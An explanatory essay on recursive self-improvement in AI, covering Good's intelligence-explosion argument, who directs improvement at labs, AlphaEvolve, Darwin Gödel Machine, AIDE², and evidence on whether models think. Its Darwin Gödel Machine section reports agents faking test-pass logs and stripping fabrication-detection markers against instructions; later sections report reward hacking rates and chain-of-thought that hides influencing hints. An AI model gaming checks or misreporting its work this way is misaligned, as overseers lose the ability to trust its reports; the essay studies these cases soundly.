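# Whether AI systems can think and improve themselves, and how confidently that can be forecast 15 to 50 years ahead

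## What it means for a machine to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better system, which is then better at producing the next. The idea goes back to the early 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design even cleverer machines. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes developers who think they are getting close to RSI, but it also reports that companies define the term differently. Some count any use of an AI's feedback in making the next model, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job on its own.

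We need some idea of what can be improved in an AI system, and who has been improving it, to judge whether today's systems think and improve themselves or whether people still direct the improvement. We need the same understanding to judge how much confidence a forecast of self-directed improvement deserves for 2041 or 2076.

### Making a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network that uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into scores for what might come next. The model scores every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), a selection rule picks one, and the cycle repeats (Sunehag, 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during a phase called pre-training. People collect books, web pages and source code, choose the algorithm and the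 network's design, and start a very long calculation that adjusts the weights until the network predicts the text well.

A model's training compute is the number of calculations used to train it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review, puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 calculations, which is a hundred million billion billion. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a new method produces an equally good model with half the calculations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses four times as many calculations as last year, with a method three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. An AI system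 could more easily take over the work of improving efficiency, which comes from ideas and experiments, than that of increasing training compute, which requires chips, power stations and money.

According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the scientists behind that review see gains shifting towards post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much of the recent progress in code and mathematics. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and if the answer is right, training makes similar text more likely in future. Somebody has to supply the problems and the checks. According to Sunehag, Scale AI, a company that sells training material, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects supporting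 model training involved reinforcement learning environments.

Finally, the scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A typical scaffold builds a prompt, asks the model for an answer, tests the answer, and either returns it or tries again. Engineers can change a scaffold without retraining the model.

For most of the field's history, people did all of this. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes roughly how this changed there. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then chatbots supplied short snippets of code, which people pasted in. From 2025, agents (models connected to software that lets them act on a computer) wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. By mid-2026, they were also running code and handing hours of work to other agents. People still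 mostly chose which problems to work on.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

An early version, in Good (1962), reads almost like a recipe. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend a great deal more to get a baby's, a little more again to get the baby Newton's, then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Step by step it goes like this:

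1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers in their turn, and they go on finding large improvements.
5. So machine intelligence climbs until human intelligence is far behind: an "intelligence explosion".

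Steps 2 and 3 are close to true by definition. Step 1 is a forecast, which Good supported with a guess that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good never spelled out. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks it is the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he lists ways it could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or it may have little to do with skill at design. Returns may also shrink, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case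 every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain over infinitely many generations approaches only about 21%. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, made a related point that if people can build a machine that equals them, and that machine can build another equal, this does not logically imply improvement without limit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea more precise with the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention, and that may start out very unintelligent. Unlike Good's machine, it doesn't have to begin above the human level, but it does have to be good enough at improving itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that people could not use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to give themselves larger brains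 or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms directly. He leaves open how large the returns would be, and sketches scenarios in which the process dies out, blends into ordinary economic growth, or leads to an intelligence explosion.

Most of the ability of today's models is in their weights, and it takes a laboratory to produce new ones, so a program that edits its own source code is a poor model of how they improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore uses a concept of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that can include a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

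### Four things that go by the name

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The question is fair because people use "self-improvement" for changes to four different things.

| What improves | What happens | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The model drafts, checks and rewrites its reply to one problem | A better reply from an unchanged model |
| A scaffold | An AI system rewrites the prompts, tools, stored notes or control program around a model | Better performance on later tasks, with the same weights |
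| The weights | A model generates or grades material and then trains on it | A changed model, usually of the same design |
| A successor | AI systems help design, train and test a new model | A new system, which may or may not be better at making the next |

Revising an answer is the most common form of self-improvement and the least relevant here. In Sunehag's terms, it gives the same system more computation on the current task, and the system starts the next task no better than it started this one. Good, by contrast, was talking about successor systems. Many systems labelled "self-improving" modify the scaffold or the weights, which can be useful but leaves the training method, the network design and the goal as people set them.

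Any of the four can run as a closed loop, an improvement cycle that goes from proposal to tested successor with no human step. The successor may be only a new draft or a new scaffold. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a minimal version of such a loop, in which a modified agent *q* is proposed to replace the current agent *p*, and the swap goes ahead only if a checker *V* gives *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1. The paper proves that, for agents expressive enough to refer to themselves, no checking program that always finishes can be both sound (it never passes a change that fails to improve the agent) and complete (it never rejects one that improves it).

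The theorem rules out a perfect general-purpose judge, but a checker that rejects many good changes and almost never accepts a bad one could still drive a lot of progress. The practical problem is also one of judging changes reliably. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues that every self-improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement, and that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can go. Timing a piece of code is easy to automate, but deciding whether a line of research deserves another six months is much harder to automate.

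### Taking part, taking over, speeding up

AI already takes part in its own improvement. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In September the company said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. A weaker form of the practice is older. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

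Full automation would mean that no human step remains in the work, and AI can take on much more of the work without reaching that point. When one part of a job speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall speedup, a rule computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, the whole job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic ran into a version of this limit when Claude was producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

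Self-sustaining acceleration is a further condition. It means that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. A laboratory with no people in it will slow down, as Chalmers's shrinking series does, if each improvement is harder to find than the one before and the new models are not sufficiently better at finding them. Sunehag's criterion for RSI is meant to test for this kind of acceleration, and a fully automated laboratory could fail it from the start. It requires that a successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and that such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

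Faster progress also doesn't show that the test has been passed, because progress can speed up simply when more work goes into it. Sunehag's example is GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which reported 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier. People direct and review much of that work, and some of it becomes training data for later models. Models can therefore improve faster by the calendar even if each comparable improvement takes more total work than the last. Accelerating AI capability is weak evidence of recursion unless the growth in inputs has been accounted for.

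### The claim that people have done the driving

Improvement is human-driven when people choose the goals, design the changes, judge the results or supply the resources. Sceptics claim that all machine improvement so far has been human-driven. A weak version of this claim, which counts any improvement as human-driven if people paid for the electricity, will probably stay true for a long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly does not require a process to be independent of human infrastructure to count as autonomous, but it does call for specifying how much humans are involved and at which points.

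The strong version is about who controls the content of the improvement. On this view, people have in every case so far decided what "better" meant, built or approved the way to measure it, and picked the results that went into the next model. The AI system searched only within limits that people had set. The work would slow down without the AI, but it would stop or lose direction without the people. Claude's 80% share of the code would then reveal very little about who directs the improvement, just as the huge share of arithmetic done by calculators in an engineering firm reveals very little about who designs the bridges.

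Anthropic's own account supports much of this. It reports large remaining gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and one employee there describes an arrangement in which humans have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them. But the same account contradicts one part of the sceptic's case. In engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, so it is no longer true across the board that people design the changes. Anthropic also doubts that what people still contribute is as decisive as it sounds. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as big as the Transformer (the network design behind current models) arrive years apart. The sceptic has to hold that goal-setting and final judgement steer everything else, even though people spend few hours on them. That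 seems right for 2026, but it describes only the record so far, and one could accept it and still expect AI systems to improve themselves without human direction within a few years.

### Fifteen years and fifty

Forecasters looking ahead to 2041 can base their forecasts on the training methods, chip factories and main laboratories that exist today. Roughly, they have to judge whether current trends will continue until AI can set goals and exercise research judgement, or stall before then. They will also find out fairly soon if they are badly wrong.

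Very little of this helps with forecasting 2076. Errors in growth rates compound. If an input could grow by either 20% or 40% a year, the high and low estimates differ by a factor of 10 after fifteen years and by a factor of more than 2,000 after fifty. Fifteen years might bring one or two ideas on the scale of the Transformer, while fifty could bring many more and see today's methods fall out of use. A longer period also allows more time for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent machines from improving themselves.

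A forecaster need not be less sure about everything in 2076 than in 2041, however. Anything that has happened by 2041 will also have happened by 2076, so the probability that closed-loop improvement has occurred cannot be lower at the later date. An event with a steady 3% chance each year has a 37% chance of happening within fifteen years and a 78% chance within fifty. Chalmers's view in 2010 followed this pattern. Human-level AI within three decades would have surprised him, yet he gave it better than even odds before 2100. The fifty-year figure depends almost entirely on two assumptions, that the event is possible and that its annual chance stays at 3% for half a century.

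In 2076, "has self-improvement ever happened?" and "is it happening now?" could also have different answers, because self-improvement that took off in 2045 could have run into diminishing returns by 2060. The answers are much less likely to differ at fifteen years.

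## Deciding whether a current AI system thinks

Whether Claude or ChatGPT thinks depends on what one accepts as evidence. For some people, solving problems that normally take thought is enough. Others want to know how the system reached its answer, since a student who has memorised the answers can pass an exam without reasoning. Still others hold that thinking requires understanding what one is doing, or having some experience of doing it. Current systems perform extremely well, at least in mathematics and programming. The evidence about how they reach their answers is mixed, and there is no agreed test for experience.

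### Performance

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) pointed out that settling "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words would mean taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

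Researchers now usually ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 such games, in which the interrogator had five minutes to chat with one person and one AI system at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, convinced the interrogator that it was the human in 73% of its games. Without those instructions, it did so in 36%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, did so in 23%.

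The gap between 73% and 36% is a good reason not to treat this as a test of thinking, because the model was the same in both conditions and mainly its manner changed. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake, so showing more knowledge could make a machine less likely to pass.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test of performance, and imitating a person's manner doesn't help with it. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers occur. It had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification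 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of their work together. An older argument by Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis in an easier setting, using zeros that count several times over, which have no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified problem, and he steered the work towards a comparable situation in the real one. This led them to replace the repeated zeros with chains of theta lifts (operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another). Claude suggested that the chain's length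 should be √*X* for a sum over prime powers up to *X*. Alpöge reports tens of suggestions as striking as this one.

| Part of the work | Alpöge | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chose it | No reported part |
| Line of attack | Saw which ideas to combine and where to apply them | Explored the possibilities with him |
| Key steps | Supplied the starting intuition | Suggested many of them, including the length of the chain |
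| Technical argument | Had little mastery of some of the mathematics | Supplied most of it near the end |
| Formal proof in Lean | Shared | Shared |

Nobody would ask whether a human colleague who suggested the √*X* chain had been thinking, so by the standard of performance, Claude was thinking. But Claude was not working alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without a brilliant mathematician driving the process. An earlier attempt fits that view. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had simply challenged an unreleased version of Claude to attack the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The two attempts aren't directly comparable, because Alpöge's project also drew on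 a result that OpenAI published in October.

Marcus's point is also less general than it may sound. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the Riemann proof as unlike other recent AI results because it seems to have needed its human guide. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that the model had used human mathematics but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

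Marcus has a better argument about how far the ability extends. Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, also accepts that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test, including making better AI. How well these methods could improve AI therefore depends largely on how much of AI research has such a test.

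### Process: the puzzle experiments

Most leading models now write out long working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked whether this working amounts to general reasoning, using four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of *N* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

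"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write out their working, with similar models that don't. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and neither kind solved any of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less working, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move version of that puzzle almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, perhaps because the web contains far more worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi.

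Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began partly as a joke and contains some errors, but it identified a serious flaw in the Apple team's tests. The tests included river crossings with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that writing out tens of thousands of moves runs into limits on output length. When he asked models for a short program to generate the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they could write one.

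Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then reran two of the puzzles. When given only solvable river crossings, models could handle more than 100 pairs. The earlier tower results held up better, since models still struggled at around 8 disks, or 255 moves, even when they could work in smaller stages. Output limits therefore do not fully explain the difficulty.

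Rare errors explain some of the remaining failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 0.999^1023, or 36%, chance of finishing 10 disks without a mistake. At 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, its chance is practically zero. Success on the whole puzzle can therefore collapse sharply even if the error rate on each move stays constant and very low. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) got around this by splitting the 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 single moves, having a model answer each one several times, and taking a vote. The system made no errors. However, the researchers had divided the puzzle into steps themselves, which was arguably the hard part of the thinking.

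The puzzle results still show that a model's chain of thought can fail to carry out a procedure the model can state. The results concern models from early 2025, so they don't establish a lasting limit.

### Process: looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the calculation inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then changed these features to see what happened to the output. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit",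 and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

The couplet experiment shows that a language model can look ahead even though it produces one token at a time. The network already represented a word it had not yet written, and changing that representation changed the words leading up to it. This is evidence of planning over one line of verse, which is far simpler than planning a research programme. The researchers also said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

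The same work shows that a model's account of how it thinks can be wrong. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining two calculations, one that estimated the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested such self-reports more directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, which is too rarely to be much use for finding faults. It almost never reported a concept when Lindsey had injected nothing. Since the conversation gave no clue to the concept, the correct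 reports must have depended on the model's internal state.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review such studies in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection". They argue that fully autonomous self-improvement requires a system that can simulate its own workings and can obtain and modify an adequate description of itself. This is hard for a model on its own but easier for a research system made of many AI agents, which can open the files containing the weights and training code and run the kind of experiment that Lindsey ran. The agents can therefore study a model's workings without relying on introspection.

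A model's written working can omit what influenced its answer, so it is not necessarily a better guide to the process than a self-report after the fact. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39%.

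Written reasoning may be least informative when a hint is simple, because a model can follow such a hint without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always wrote out the decoding. Written reasoning thus seems fairly reliable when the model needs it to get the answer, but much less reliable as a full list of what influenced the answer.

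### Understanding and experience

The philosopher John Searle argued that even perfect performance would not be enough to show that a computer thinks. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and passes out the characters it specifies. These are excellent answers, but the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle says that a computer running a program also only handles symbols according to rules, so running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding.

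The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and the person is only one part of it. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders say this assumes what it is meant to prove, because the person's head might then contain a second system that does understand. Another objection, the robot reply, is that the symbols would have meaning if cameras and limbs connected the system to the world. Searle thought cameras would only supply more symbols. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle held that this would copy only the structure of the signals, and not the properties of brains that produce understanding.

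The argument applies equally to every program, which limits its use here. If it succeeds, Claude understands no more than ELIZA does, and would understand no more even after designing its own successor. Turing had already replied to a similar objection about consciousness that nobody can directly observe another person's thinking either, and that people get by on the polite convention that everyone thinks. It is reasonable not to extend that convention to a machine, but withholding it doesn't help predict what the machine will be able to do.

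In a more practical sense, understanding also means being able to explain why something is so. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof ought to give people insight they can share, and that a machine's certificate of correctness does not. For now they have a point. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. A shorter formal proof, of 76,000 lines, appeared within five days of the original. Searle's argument would be unaffected, but if AI systems can turn this work into an explanation that number theorists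 can use in their own work, they will have shown understanding in this practical sense.

### The abilities that matter for self-improvement

An AI system could improve its successors without having any experience at all, just as natural selection produced better eyes without seeing anything. It could also have rich experiences and be hopeless at research. To judge whether AI can direct its own improvement, researchers need to test particular abilities, both in small experiments like those above and in tests of whole research projects:

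- **Choosing problems.** Give the system a broad aim and a fixed budget, and compare the problems it picks with those that experts pick. The Riemann proof is no evidence of this ability, because Alpöge chose the problem.
- **Breaking a problem into steps.** The million-move tower shows how much a model can do once somebody has found the right division. The system should have to find it.
- **Judging results.** Have the system rank experiments or proposed changes before anyone knows which will prove useful, in areas where no program like Lean can decide.
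- **Noticing its own errors.** Plant mistakes in the system's earlier work, give no sign that anything is wrong, and count both the mistakes it finds and the correct steps it spoils. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models without outside feedback often failed to repair their reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. Some of those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so researchers should repeat them on current models.
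- **Knowing its chances.** A system that allocates its own computing power has to estimate which projects will work. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave an effort like Alpöge's a 0.05% chance of success within a 40-day window, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Claude did go on to identify several mistakes in that forecast, but a self-improving system would have to catch such mistakes before it had spent the computing power.

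## Finding out who did the improving in systems called self-improving

A system can have several of these abilities and still have done little of the work behind its own improvement. Developers have used the label "self-improving" for programs that learn a board game, programs that speed up chips and programs that edit their own code, and people did very different amounts of the work in each case. Seven questions help to establish who did what:

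1. What changed? It may have been an answer, a scaffold, the weights or a whole successor. If the system improved something separate, such as a chip, that counts as self-improvement only if the system later benefits from it.
2. Who set the goal? In practice this usually means finding out who wrote the score that the system tries to raise.
3. Who proposed the change? An AI system may have written the new code, but only after a person picked the part it could rewrite.
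4. Who judged the change? Something selected it over the alternatives, and a person may then have decided whether to put it to use.
5. Who supplied the computing power and the data?
6. Was the improved system then better at improving?
7. Did the gain hold on tasks outside the loop? Tasks that the loop used for choosing between versions can't settle this, because the version with the highest of many noisy scores is partly just the luckiest.

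Question 6 matters most for RSI, and a rising score doesn't answer it. Suppose a system gains 0.1 points in an early round and 0.8 in a later one. It may have become better at improving itself, or the later version may have been easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that no number of ordinary runs can separate these explanations if a given version of the system always comes with the same improver (the part that proposes changes). They recommend a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the results.

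### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built in 2017, learned to play Go from the rules alone, with no records of human games. Its neural network looked at a position and estimated how promising each move was and who would win. Training repeated three steps:

1. The network played against itself. Before each move, a search program used the network's estimates to explore many possible continuations, and it usually found a better move than the network's first guess.
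2. Training adjusted the weights so that the first guess came closer to the search's choice, and the predicted winner came closer to the actual one.
3. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That version had taken no part in the training, so the improvement held outside the self-play loop, though only in Go.

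No person took part once the program was running, so this was a closed loop over the weights. AlphaGo Zero even got better at improving in a limited way, because a better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better examples to learn from. But it couldn't change its search method, network design or training rule, and its progress slowed as it got stronger. It also had an unusual advantage, because the rules of Go determine the winner without error and with almost no computation. Researchers trying to improve a language model rarely have a test that reliable and quick.

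### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, some of which help to train its successors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop around two Gemini models, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces better ones. A person first supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator (a program that scores each attempt). AlphaEvolve then picks some of the better programs found so far and prompts the models to alter them. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best go into a database that the next round draws on.

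One program that came out of this process assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another breaks up large matrix multiplications more efficiently, which made that part of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips by May 2026.

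Gemini thus helped to shorten Gemini's training. This feedback is real but weak. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year over the last decade, equivalent to about 110 such savings every year. A shorter training run also doesn't make the next model better at finding savings, unless Google uses the time saved for more training or research.

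People do more of the work than a description of the loop suggests. In mathematics, the user typically provides the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on speeding up encryption on Google's chips, a programmer also supplies expert instructions for the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and learning which scores led the system to valid solutions.

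### Proving a change useful, or just trying it

AlphaEvolve works on whatever problem its user chooses. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much more ambitious design, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the Gödel machine as the first concept of a fully self-referential problem solver. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and the utility it should maximise. It keeps running its current program while a proof searcher, which is part of that program, looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would raise expected utility. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite.

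A Gödel machine would propose its own changes and judge them by proof, so no benchmark could mislead it, although people would still have written its utility function and axioms. Nobody runs one at scale because hardly any useful change can be proved to help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which sounds helpful but may confuse the agent, depending on its model's training and the task.

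AI systems have since become extremely good at finding formal proofs, but the searcher still has no suitable theorem to prove. Although mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly in Lean, nobody can write down axioms that specify how a language model with billions of weights will behave on next month's programming tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proof with a trial. It starts with one coding agent, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with two tools. In each round, the DGM picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later agent may build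 on it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Its new features were ones a good engineer would add, such as viewing a file by line and choosing the best of several attempts. The underlying model stayed the same. The DGM chose between agents using these same tasks, so part of the 30-point gain may be luck.

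Other tests make it unlikely that luck explains most of the gain. Running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19.0%. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages that was not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with an agent evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original.

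Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that letting improved agents make the changes helps. The comparison isn't a swap test, though, because the two runs went on to work with different agents.

The DGM's agents also cheated. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, and later treated the log as real. The researchers then scored agents on avoiding such fabrications. Some agents solved the problem, but others removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect it, although their instructions forbade this, and one of them got a perfect score. The researchers discovered this through the archive, which records every change to the code, so the automatic scoring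 still needed people to check it.

### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to raise and a fixed budget of money. It might try to train a more accurate model, for instance. The agent sees one score as it works, but it is graded on private data it never sees. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that version if its average grade is higher. Every version has the same budget, so none can win by spending more.

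In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and kept 7, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's own production agent, which people had spent two years engineering, scored 0.749. One improvement had the agent switch between five strategies for writing solutions rather than keep refining a single approach. Another had it summarise earlier attempts instead of repeating them in full, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on some tests.

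A loop like this will accept some rewrites by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that if none of 99 proposals is really better, and the errors in their scores are independent, the loop will still accept about 4.2 on average. Weco AI's two other full runs accepted two and four. The count of seven is therefore not very impressive, but the timing is, because lucky acceptances become rarer as the score to beat goes up. By the same calculation, only about 1.4 should fall in the last three quarters of the run, and five did.

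Tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence still. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on four such benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was new to it. On a separate set of chip-programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure) fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last. The production agent's rate was 39%.

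But the production agent, which people had built, wrote the rewrites throughout the eight days, so the research agent did not literally improve itself. Weco AI then ran a version of the swap test, which it calls the ignition test. It put the best research agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which is fair, since three runs each are too few to detect a modest difference.

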